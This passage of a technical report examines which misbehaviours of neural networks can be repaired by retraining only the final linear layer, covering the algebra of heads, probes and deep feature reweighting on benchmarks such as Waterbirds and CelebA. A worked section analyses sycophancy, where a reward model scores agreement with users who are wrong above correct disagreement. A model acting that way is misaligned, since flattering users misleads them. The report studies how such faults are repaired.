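# What alignment failures can be repaired by editing only a final linear layer

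## What a final linear layer does and what changing it can do

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before and passes on a new list. In most networks the last layer is the simplest. It computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds a constant to each sum, and the results are the network's scores. Engineers call this final linear layer the head. The earlier layers turn an input, such as a photograph or a conversation, into the list of numbers the head receives. This list is called the hidden representation and is usually written h.

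The head can be tiny compared with the rest of the model. In Mistral-7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, the representation h has 4,096 numbers (Lee and Kondor, 2026, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*). A head that turns this h into a single score has 4,096 weights and one constant.

Changing only the head takes less computation than almost any other edit to a trained model, because the frozen (unchanged) layers compute h just once for each example and the rest is linear algebra. The alternative is a representation change, which alters earlier layers so that the same input yields a different h. That usually means further training of many more weights, and its side effects are harder to predict. Much of the answer to which misbehaviours can be repaired by changing the head follows from the algebra alone, so it can be worked out before making the edit.

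### What counts as an alignment failure

In this report, an alignment failure is a model acting on something other than what its makers or users intend, which is close to common usage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS, applies "misaligned" to systems with "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces such failures to two sources. In specification gaming, the reward or training data give the system incentives its designers did not want. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data and produces undesired outputs only in new situations.

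*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that people often infer misalignment from bad outcomes after the fact, although an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. It proposes specifying the target beforehand. A repair requires this anyway, because nobody can fit a new final layer without first writing down which outputs would have been right.

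This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from image classifiers. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives the standard example. If most photographs of cows in a training set also show green grass, grass predicts the label "cow", and a network that relies on grass will do well until it is shown a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is the core feature, which defines the right answer, while the grass is a spurious feature, which only correlates with the right answer in the training data. Mislabelling a cow is not a serious alignment failure, but it is a simple case of goal misgeneralization in which nobody disputes the intended answer.

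The same structure appears in language models. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to explain why training on a narrow data set can make a chat model misbehave broadly. Every example in the curated data pairs the task with a particular persona, so the two are statistically indistinguishable, and the model carries the persona over to unrelated prompts.

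### The head in its three forms

Every head discussed here computes

z = Wh + b

where W is a matrix with one row of weights for each output and b holds one constant, the bias, for each output. Output i is z_i = w_i·h + b_i. The dot stands for multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products.

A classifier's W has one row per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Class i scores higher than class j when (w_i − w_j)·h + (b_i − b_j) is positive, so only the differences between rows matter. As Lee and Kondor note, adding the same vector to every row leaves the output probabilities unchanged. The values of h at which two classes tie form a hyperplane, a flat surface with a different class scoring higher on each side.

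A reward model scores a response by how much people are likely to prefer it. Developers use the scores to train a language model, called the policy, or to pick the best of several responses. The reward model's head has a single row of weights, w, and a bias, b, so the score is r = w·h + b. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which h is the final layer's state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the text. Two responses' scores differ by w·(h₁ − h₂), because the bias cancels, as does anything else that adds the same amount to both scores.

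A language model's head, also called its output layer or unembedding, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. It gives each token a score, the logit, which the softmax function turns into a probability. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) writes an edit to the head as W + ΔW, where W is the head's original weight matrix and the layers below are held fixed. For any two candidate tokens with rows u₁ and u₀, the log odds of the first over the second are h·(u₁ − u₀), where h is the vector the head receives from the layers below. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation.

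A final-layer edit has a wider effect in a language model than in a classifier, which outputs only one score. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the next input. An edit that changes the first word of an answer therefore also changes every later h, even though the frozen layers still compute the same function.

### The same representation always gets the same output

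If two inputs produce the same h, Wh + b is the same for both, whatever W and b are. So if the network has discarded the difference between a case it should accept and a case it should refuse, no final-layer edit can restore it.

Two inputs rarely have exactly the same representation in practice, but nearly identical representations are not rare. The scores of two inputs differ by w·(h − h′), which is at most the length of w times the distance between the representations. If that distance is 0.01, a head needs a weight vector of length at least 100 to separate the scores by 1. Such a vector also magnifies any noise along its direction at least a hundredfold, so the information that distinguishes two inputs can be present in their representations but of little use.

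Adding more linear layers before the head does not help, because inserting a map h → Mh + c gives W(Mh + c) + b = (WM)h + (Wc + b), which is just another head on the old h. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that such a map also leaves the separability of the classes unchanged, provided it merges no two points. Changing the representation helps only if no linear map of the old h could produce the same change.

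### A repair needs a hyperplane

For a yes-or-no decision, let A be the representations that should score above zero and B those that should score below. A linear head can get all of them right only if some hyperplane separates A from B.

A hyperplane can separate finite sets A and B exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. The convex hull of a set consists of all weighted averages of its points. If the two hulls shared a point, its score would have to be both an average of positive numbers and an average of negative numbers, which is impossible. A reward head must score the better response in each pair above the worse one, so w·(h₊ − h₋) must be positive for every pair. A suitable w exists exactly when no weighted average of these differences is zero.

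A and B must include the cases the model already gets right. Otherwise a repair is trivial, since a head that answers "no" to everything fixes every wrong "yes". Wei and colleagues have a measure that suits this situation. They find the halfspace (one side of a hyperplane) that contains all of A and the fewest points of B, divide that number of B points by the size of A, and subtract the result from 1. If A has 100 points and the best halfspace still contains 10 points of B, the measure is 0.9. It reaches 1 only when separation is complete. Keeping all of A may let in only a few points of B even if keeping all of B would let in many points of A, so anyone repairing a safety failure has to decide which set to protect.

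With several classes, the requirement becomes a set of inequalities, one for each wrong class in each case. Because these are all linear in W and b, a solver can either compute a patch or prove that none exists.

### Fixing the known failures proves little

Now take n inputs whose representations are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Let them be the columns of a matrix H, and let D hold the changes in output that would put each case right. The edit

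ΔW = D(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ

satisfies ΔW·H = D, as multiplying out shows. Every one of the n outputs lands exactly where it should.

The formula can fit random labels in D as well as it fits meaningful ones. If h has 4,096 numbers, it can fit up to 4,096 independent cases. A team with a few hundred documented failures can therefore generally eliminate all of them by editing the head, but will learn almost nothing about whether the model still relies on grass.

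Suppose the edit repairs a single failure h₁. The edit is then D·h₁ᵀ/‖h₁‖², where ‖h₁‖ is the length of h₁, and it changes the output for another input h by D times (h₁·h)/‖h₁‖². If the two representations have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the second input gets 90% of the change, whether or not it needed one. Only inputs with representations at right angles to h₁ are unaffected. This spillover is not in itself a defect, because it is also how a good repair generalizes. But only a test on new inputs, including some the model handled correctly before the edit, can distinguish a good repair from one that just happens to work on the known failure.

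### Projection before the head is an edit to the head

A popular intervention leaves the weights alone and edits h as the model runs. The researcher finds a direction p, of length 1, that seems to carry an unwanted property, and subtracts the component of h along it:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

This is a projection of strength α. At α = 1 it removes the component entirely, at α = 0.5 it halves it, and above 1 it overshoots and flips the sign. Feeding h′ to the head gives

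w·h′ = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p) = (w − α(w·p)p)·h

Subtracting α(h·p)p from the input h before scoring it gives the same score as keeping the original h and changing the weights from w to w − α(w·p)p. For instance, with w = (2, 1), p = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 1, the new weights are (0.8, −0.6). The score of h = (1, 2) falls from 4 to −0.4, whether one projects p out of h or edits w.

So an "activation" intervention at this point in the network is equivalent to a final-layer edit, and all the limits above apply to it. Fein and colleagues project out several directions at once, after making them perpendicular to one another, and the same algebra applies with one subtraction per direction. Steering by adding a fixed vector v to h just before the head is also equivalent to a final-layer edit, because it amounts to adding Wv to the bias. In a reward model, that new bias cancels out of every comparison between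 responses. The equivalence for projection holds only if the projection comes immediately before the head. Many language models rescale the final vector first, so h must be the vector after rescaling. A projection halfway up the network is followed by nonlinear layers, so there may be no change to the head that reproduces it.

Once the direction p is fixed, projection has only one free parameter, α, so it is much less able to fit noise than a freely chosen ΔW. It cannot memorize a few hundred failures, but it depends heavily on choosing the right p.

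### A worked example: agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear, is an example of how these limits combine. Suppose a user takes a side on a yes-or-no question and a reward model scores a response. Let a = 1 if the response agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and let c = 1 if the user is right and −1 if the user is wrong. The response is correct when it agrees with a user who is right or disagrees with a user who is wrong, so the desired score is the product a·c.

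Suppose first that h contains only a and c. A head gives the score ua + vc + b for some weights u and v. The scores of the two correct responses add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the two incorrect ones. No head works, because the correct responses must score above zero and the incorrect ones below zero, which would make 2b both positive and negative.

The head also fails when choosing between two responses to the same user. Because c is the same for both, its weight cancels, and the agreeing response scores 2u higher regardless of who is right. The head can only score agreement higher every time, score disagreement higher every time, or score the two equally. Setting u to zero removes the sycophancy, but also any preference for agreeing with people who are right.

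Lee and Kondor tested this case experimentally. They embedded two ±1 inputs in a 64-dimensional space, labelled each example by whether the two inputs were equal, and trained a linear classifier. It scored 0.501, which is chance, and more data would not have helped. A classifier that could also use products of coordinates scored 1.000.

If earlier layers have already computed the product, so that h = (a, c, a·c), the head can reward correctness just by putting its weight on the third coordinate. A sycophantic head might instead have weights (2, 0, 1), which reward agreement more than correctness. The table shows this head's scores before and after two different projections of strength 1.

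| Response | Desired sign | Weights (2, 0, 1) | After removing agreement | After removing a mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a user who is right | + | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Disagrees with a user who is right | − | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Agrees with a user who is wrong | − | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Disagrees with a user who is wrong | + | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Removing the pure agreement direction (1, 0, 0) leaves the weights (0, 0, 1), which completely repairs the sycophancy. The last column shows what can go wrong. Someone might estimate the agreement direction by subtracting the average h over disagreeing responses from the average over agreeing ones. If all the examples involve users who are right, agreement and correctness coincide, and the difference points along (1, 0, 1). Projecting that out leaves the weights (0.5, 0, −0.5). The model now has no preference between agreeing and disagreeing when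 the user is right, but it still prefers agreeing with a user who is wrong, by the same margin as before.

Fitting a new head on the same unbalanced examples would have the same problem, because a and a·c can't be distinguished on those examples. For this reason, deep feature reweighting, which fits a new head to image classifiers, needs data in which the core and spurious features don't always occur together.

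The second version of h often seems to be the more realistic one. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses an earlier observation that directions for such products (XORs) are common in trained models, even where they have no evident use. In the paper's own toy network, the product is readable but needs larger weights than the basic feature, up to about 13.3 compared with 4. A fitting procedure that penalizes large weights, as most do, will therefore favor plain agreement when the data permit either reading. When Fein and colleagues tried a linear edit on real reward models, they could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or making the model worse in some other way. Either version of h could produce that result, since a missing product coordinate or a mixed direction would be enough to cause it.

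### Linear probes

Researchers usually find out what h contains by training a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts some property from frozen representations. Lee and colleagues trace the method to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used it to track how readable a task becomes from layer to layer. A property is linearly decodable if a probe can predict it from h on inputs the probe wasn't trained on.

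A probe at the last layer can be used for repair, although most of the literature treats probes as diagnostic tools. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points out that a probe on the final representation h takes the same input as the output head and has the same form, a weighted sum plus a constant. A probe that predicts the intended answer from h is therefore a candidate replacement head, and its accuracy on new inputs estimates how well the repaired model would do.

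This changes how much some familiar criticisms of probing matter. One is that a probe shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues insist on keeping these two claims separate. The objection is serious when the goal is to explain the model's behaviour, but available, unused information helps a repair because the new head will use it.

Other criticisms still apply. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations, so a probe can reproduce the fault it was meant to fix. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) warns that high accuracy may also come from the probe's own capacity or from information already plain in the input. The standard control is to train the same probe on shuffled labels and measure its accuracy.

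Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, add to this doubt. They fed pairs of numbers through an untrained network with random weights. Once the hidden layer was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered the numbers almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. But the two numbers accounted for about 99% of the variation in the representation of the trained network (with a penalty on large weights), and only about 20% in the random one. Readouts from the random network also did worse outside the training range unless the network was very wide. A head can use a readable feature regardless of how it got into h, but a feature that is readable on familiar inputs may stop being readable on unfamiliar ones. Goal misgeneralization is a failure on unfamiliar inputs, so tests on new inputs have to include some that differ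 in kind from the old ones.

A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy but "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy. Colour is ownership multiplied by whose turn it is, so the product problem also occurs in a network that was not built to demonstrate it.

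The survey also reports that linear probes tend to work best in the middle of a language model. In one 28-layer model, probes for sycophancy, truthfulness and several other traits peaked at layer 15. A probe's success in the middle of a network therefore doesn't show that the head can use the same information, because the head receives only the final h.

Whether a final-layer edit can repair a failure depends on whether h contains the information that the intended behaviour needs, whether a linear probe can read that information on new inputs, and whether a head can act on it without disturbing behaviour that has to stay. If the information is missing or no weighted sum can extract it, earlier layers have to change. If it is readable but entangled with something worth keeping, a final-layer edit will have some effect, but it will also cause errors in cases that used to be right.

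## Classifiers that rely on backgrounds, gender or other misleading cues

Waterbirds is a set of composite pictures for testing whether an image classifier relies on backgrounds. Each picture shows a bird cut from one collection of photographs and pasted onto a landscape from another. The classifier has to decide whether the bird is a landbird, such as a woodpecker, or a waterbird, such as a gull. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 show waterbirds on water, 184 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land. A classifier that looked only at the background would therefore get 95% of the training pictures right.

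Each combination of label and background is a group. Average accuracy hides failures in the small groups, so the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group.

### Deep feature reweighting

A new head can repair a classifier that mislabels waterbirds on land only if the frozen layers have learned what a waterbird looks like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a method they call deep feature reweighting:

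1. Train a network in the ordinary way, minimizing its average error on all the training data. For Waterbirds they used ResNet-50, an image network that had already learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the head and freeze everything else. Run held-out pictures, which the network has not trained on, through the frozen layers and save h for each. In ResNet-50, h has 2,048 numbers.
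3. Balance the held-out set by keeping every picture from the smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each of the others. In the balanced set, the background no longer predicts the label.
4. Fit a new head to the balanced set by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat the balancing and fitting ten times with different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

With labels y of 1 and −1, the fitting step minimizes

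Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))) + λ Σ |w_j|

The first sum runs over the pictures and penalizes wrong or low-confidence answers. The second runs over the weights and is the L1 penalty, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The L1 penalty matters because the balanced Waterbirds set has only about 500 pictures, far fewer than the head's 2,048 weights. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it.

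Averaging the weights works because the head is linear. For every picture, the averaged head gives exactly the average of the ten heads' scores, but it takes no more compute to run than one head. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, a single head reached 85% accuracy in its worst group, and an average of three reached 88.6%.

The new head also works much better when it is trained on data the network has not seen. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA with held-out data, but only 80.7% with a balanced subset of the original training data. The network has partly memorized its training pictures, so it represents them differently from new pictures, and a head fitted to those representations is less accurate on new pictures.

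### What the network had already learned

To test whether networks had learned to recognise the birds themselves, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the original final layer and replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on the usual mix of backgrounds scored 73.8% in its worst group on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. Another network, which had seen waterbirds only on water during training, scored 38.4% on ordinary pictures and 94% on grey. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start scored 95.5%, so relying on backgrounds had barely harmed how well the other networks learned to recognise birds.

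The score of a complete picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The background therefore adds a separate term to w·h, and in the rare groups this term can outweigh the bird's. A new head can reduce such a term.

### Gains and costs on four benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and two text datasets, using the language model BERT for the text. All figures are percentages.

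| Data set and task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean, before | Mean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird or waterbird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA: blond or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI: does one sentence contradict another, follow from it or neither | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
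| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The strongest competitor at the time was group distributionally robust optimization, which trains the whole network to reduce the error of its worst group and needs a group label for every training example. Its worst-group accuracy was 3 points higher than the new head's on MultiNLI and within 1.5 points on the other three datasets. On CivilComments it reached 69.9%, so training the earlier layers as well did not fix the low accuracy there.

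Mean accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points on three of the data sets and by 0.7 on MultiNLI. Some loss is unavoidable, because these means weight each group by its share of the training data, and in that mix the cue really does predict the label. Whether the loss matters depends on what the classifier will meet in use. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the Waterbirds experiment and took their average over a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. There the average rose, from 91.2% to 93.5%. (Their class totals also confirm that landbirds are the larger class in training. Kirichenko and colleagues' description of the four groups has the two kinds of bird the wrong way round.)

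Another experiment suggests how a developer could use a small supply of counterexamples. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the rare groups from ordinary training and used them only to fit the head. On CivilComments, the network trained without them scored 8.4% in its worst group, and the new head raised this to 66.5%. Using the same counterexamples in both stages gave 58.0%.

### When the core feature is missing or weak

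Kirichenko and colleagues made the method fail with Dominoes, images that place one picture above another. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, which determines the label and is harder to recognize, shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. When the top half agreed with the label in every training image, the classifier had 0% accuracy on its worst group.

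A new head still repaired the versions with digits and clothing, but not the version with cars and trucks. To measure what the original training had contributed, the researchers trained a separate network on the top halves alone, then fitted a head to its representations of the complete images. This network had trained only on zeros and ones, yet it reached 61.4% on cars and trucks, where guessing gives 50%. The network trained on complete images did about as well, so it had learned almost nothing about vehicles from its training.

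The same comparison makes the apparent success with clothing less impressive. The digits-only network scored 92.1% on coats and dresses, about as well as the network that had trained on them. General features for recognizing simple shapes were apparently enough for the new head to classify clothing. Training on complete images clearly helped only when both halves contained digits, raising accuracy from 92% to 99%. When the top half matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images instead of all of them, the core feature was easy to read from h in every version.

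Replacing the final layer gradually becomes less effective as the misleading cue matches the class more often. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with coloured digits, giving each class a usual colour and varying how often its digits had that colour. When 95% did, a new final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained with uninformative colours. At 99.5% and 100%, a new final layer raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 80.4% and 77.3%, respectively.

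The Waterbirds result also depends heavily on ImageNet pretraining. A network trained from random weights scored 6.9% in its worst group. A new head raised this to 53.9%, but mean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 62.6%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, evidently too few for the network to learn to recognize birds. A frozen ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new head. On CelebA, which has far more training pictures, a new head raised even a network trained from scratch from 39.8% to 85.0%. So a final-layer repair may still be possible when the correlation in the training data is perfect, provided that earlier training on other data has taught the network the core feature.

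*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) found in a theoretical analysis that a network learns core features well only if they have less noise than the spurious ones, meaning that they leave less of the label unexplained. Real data may not meet this condition. For example, a lesion may leave doctors unsure of the diagnosis, while a mark on the image predicts their label almost perfectly. The paper's remedy acts on the representation. It freezes certain salient features first and then trains the rest, which improved accuracy by 4.5% when the noise was large.

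*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses the order in which a network learns the two features. In its simplified model, the spurious feature is learned faster at the start of training if

β^s(2α − 1) > β^c

where β^s and β^c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. If the cue matches the label in a share α of the examples, then 2α − 1 is the correlation between them. At a 95% match the correlation is 0.9, so a cue only slightly more than 1.1 times as strong as the core feature gets ahead. Being learned late is not the same as never being learned, as the Dominoes results at 99% show. But once the cue accounts for every training example, little error remains to push the network towards anything else.

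### Texture and shape

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to change a behavior that pervades a large model. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognize objects by texture, whereas people mostly go by shape. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 21.4%. Fitting a new head on stylized ImageNet, in which an image-processing method has replaced the textures, raised it to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the stylized images gave 81.4%, so the new head achieved about a fifth of that increase. The new head also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.0% to 65.1%, and full training lowered it further, to 60.3%.

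Fitting the head on ordinary and stylized images together had a milder effect, giving a shape bias of 30.6% and an accuracy of 74.5%. Full training on the same combination gave 34.7% and 74.6%. Fitting only the head therefore gave most of the benefit on mixed data, and full training had a large advantage only when texture was useless throughout training. An ordinary network's h contains some shape information, but apparently not enough to support a classifier that depends on shape.

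Refitting the final layer also only partly reduced an ImageNet classifier's reliance on backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the classifier on images of objects placed on backgrounds from other classes. With its original features and a conventionally fitted final layer, it predicted the background's class 14.8% of the time. Fitting the final layer on images with randomly mixed backgrounds reduced this to 11.2%.

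### Why a new head helps

Later work reported that a new head seemed to improve worst-group accuracy even if the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training data, which some researchers called a free lunch. If this is true, people could repair a model without knowing what was wrong with it.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) began with a two-part explanation of why the method works. The first part was neural collapse, the tendency of training examples' representations to cluster around their class average. Common groups dominate that average, so the original head might learn to separate the common groups and little else. Held-out examples do not cluster in this way. The second part was that if a linear head can separate the data, gradient descent, the usual fitting procedure, eventually approaches the maximum-margin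 solution. This is the hyperplane that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples, and it might treat the rare groups better.

The evidence supported neither part. Hill and colleagues measured collapse as the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them. This ratio should approach zero, but it did not on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The new heads were still some distance from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin in the held-out data also did not predict its test accuracy well, with correlations below 0.3 on Waterbirds, around 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments.

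They then varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the common ones, separately in the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the total amounts of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they also trained the networks without a new head on the held-out data. A new head improved results significantly only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it made results worse when its data were less balanced. The accuracy of a new head was also very close to that of a whole network trained at the same balance. Across settings, the two accuracies had an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but the correlation was weaker on CelebA and only 0.35 in one setting there.

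In the earlier CelebA and CivilComments experiments, retraining the final layer improved worst-group accuracy because the original networks had been trained with a class-balancing method that lowers it. On Waterbirds, retraining helped because the held-out data came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set.

Perfect balance is not always best, though, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI declined as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues also do not establish why ordinary training learns core features at all, or how a better-balanced head shifts weight towards them. But it is fairly clear from their result that the improvement comes from supplying examples in which the cue and the label disagree, because refitting the head on more of the same data does little.

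### Finding the counterexamples without labels

Labelling groups is expensive, and nobody can label a cue they have not noticed. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the original model's own mistakes as a substitute. They train a network on 80% of the training data and then refit its head on the other 20%, giving example i the weight

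μ_i ∝ β exp(−γp_i)

Here p_i is the probability that the original model gives to the correct answer, β compensates for unequal class sizes, and γ sets how strongly mistakes count. At γ = 4.4, an example with p_i = 0 counts about 81 times as much as one of the same class with p_i = 1. A penalty on the distance between the head's new and old weights keeps the head from losing accuracy on the common groups.

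The 20% must be data the network has not seen, because a fully trained network makes almost no mistakes on its training set. On Waterbirds, the common groups make up 73% and 22% of the training pictures, and the rare ones about 4% and 1%. After weighting at γ = 4.4, the four groups have 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. Hill and colleagues therefore classify the method as implicit group balancing. With γ = 0, the method only balances the classes.

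Qiu and colleagues improved on the best published results for Waterbirds and MultiNLI among methods that train without group labels. They did use group labels on a validation set to choose γ and the strength of the penalty, so someone still had to know the misleading cue. About 11 pictures, a fifth of the 56 waterbirds on land, carry almost a third of the total weight. Waterbirds is also known to contain some mislabelled pictures, which this method would treat as mistakes and give extra weight.

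Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how much weighting can achieve when data are scarce. They consider two classes, with shares π₊ for the rarer and π₋ for the commoner, and let δ be the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. The usual practice is to weight the rare class by π₋/π₊. For an idealized bell-shaped distribution and a squared-error loss, the weight that makes the two classes' error rates equal is

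π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ)

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the usual weight on that class is 4, but the correct weight is 7. The formula holds only while the number of features per example (δ) is less than twice the rare class's share of the data (2π₊). In this example, no weight on the rare class can equalize the errors if there are fewer than 2.5 examples per feature. In tests on CelebA and on pictures of trucks and airplanes, scarcer data also required a heavier weight. Real features overlap in what they measure, so their effective number is smaller than a raw count suggests, and the threshold is only approximate.

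### Fairness between demographic groups

When the cue is gender, relying on it is a fairness problem as well as an accuracy problem. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured this reliance on CelebA using equalized odds, which requires a classifier to have the same error rates for men and women. They compared how often the classifier predicted "blond" for blond men and blond women, then for men and women who were not blond, and took the larger difference as the gap.

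One common approach adds a penalty for unequal error rates while training the whole network. This brought the gap to zero on the training data, but on test data it was 0.499, or about 50 percentage points. The network had enough freedom to satisfy the penalty on the pictures it had seen without becoming any fairer in general. Refitting only the head left it much less room to do this:

| What was trained | Gap on training data | Gap on test data | Test accuracy |
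|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.000 | 0.499 | 91.4% |
| Head only | 0.308 | 0.327 | 91.3% |
| Head only, on balanced data | 0.100 | 0.207 | 90.8% |
| Head only, with penalty | 0.177 | 0.153 | 90.1% |
| Head only, on balanced data with penalty | 0.031 | 0.107 | 89.2% |

On a second set of faces, the task was to tell whether someone was over 35. Combining balancing with the penalty gave a gap between men and women of 0.026, compared with 0.141 from training the whole network. Accuracy was also lower, at 78.1% compared with 80.4%.

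The balanced CelebA data included every blond man in the training and validation sets, so the network had already trained on most of them. Given how much fresh data helped Kirichenko and colleagues, these figures may understate what a new head can do. However, equal error rates do not show that a head ignores gender, because it could also achieve them by using the gender information in h to cancel the bias.

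### When features mix the cue with the core

Le and colleagues used deep feature reweighting to distinguish malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. The researchers pasted patches into some malignant photographs to create this missing group for refitting and testing.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
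|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The repair raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, previously the worst group, by 21 points, which is a success by the usual measure. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17 points, and overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%. Much of the change seems to come from the classifier calling any lesion malignant more readily, which could be sensible in a screening tool but doesn't mean it has stopped using the patch. In both classes, the repaired classifier does better on lesions with patches, possibly because the new head can tell pasted patches from real ones. If so, it has learned a new misleading cue from the data meant to remove the old one.

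Le and colleagues examined the repaired model's features to see whether it still relied on the patch. The L1 penalty had set 96% of the head's weights to zero. Some of the dropped features responded to patches and hardly at all to lesions. Some of the retained features responded only to lesions, but others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Because the head still uses these features, the repaired model remains susceptible to the cue. The evidence is a few example images with maps of where each feature responds, and the researchers warn that these maps may be inaccurate and that the finding may not carry over to other data.

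In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) measured this kind of mixing and traced much of it to the network's pooling step. Image networks of this type produce a set of grids, each recording where in the picture some pattern appears. The pooling step averages each grid into a single number, and these numbers make up h. On Dominoes images, a typical grid responded to the misleading digit in some places and to the real object in others. Individual positions usually responded to just one of the two, but averaging combined them.

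One experiment measured reliance on the core feature by replacing one half of an image at a time with the same half of another image and recording how much the output changed. The half containing the core feature accounted for 69.9% of the total effect in the original classifier, 81.6% after deep feature reweighting, and 95.6% in a network trained without the misleading correlation.

A linear head can sometimes remove a spurious cue even when the features mix it with the core signal. For example, if one feature equals c + s and another equals c − s, where c is the core signal and s the spurious cue, adding them gives 2c. The 81.6% result is therefore better evidence of a limit than the mixing is, though some of the shortfall may come from fitting the head on a small data set.

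Chew and Wang instead replace plain averaging with a weighted average whose weights depend on the picture, and train this new pooling step together with the head on the same balanced data. This makes a small change to the representation and raises the core half's share of the effect to 95.2%. They compared this method with a new head on six benchmarks, using networks trained from scratch. The table gives the combined accuracy on the groups in which the cue is misleading, so the figures are not comparable with the worst-group results above.

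| Data set | Original | New head | New pooling and head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| SpuCo-Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

The new pooling step is better every time, by 1 to 4 points, but the head alone gives 57% to 86% of the combined improvement. The pooling step's advantage disappears when the cue and the core feature occupy the same pixels, as with coloured digits, because neither then appears at a position without the other. Both methods improved when Chew and Wang trained the original network with an objective designed to produce better features.

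## Which layers to retrain for which kind of shift

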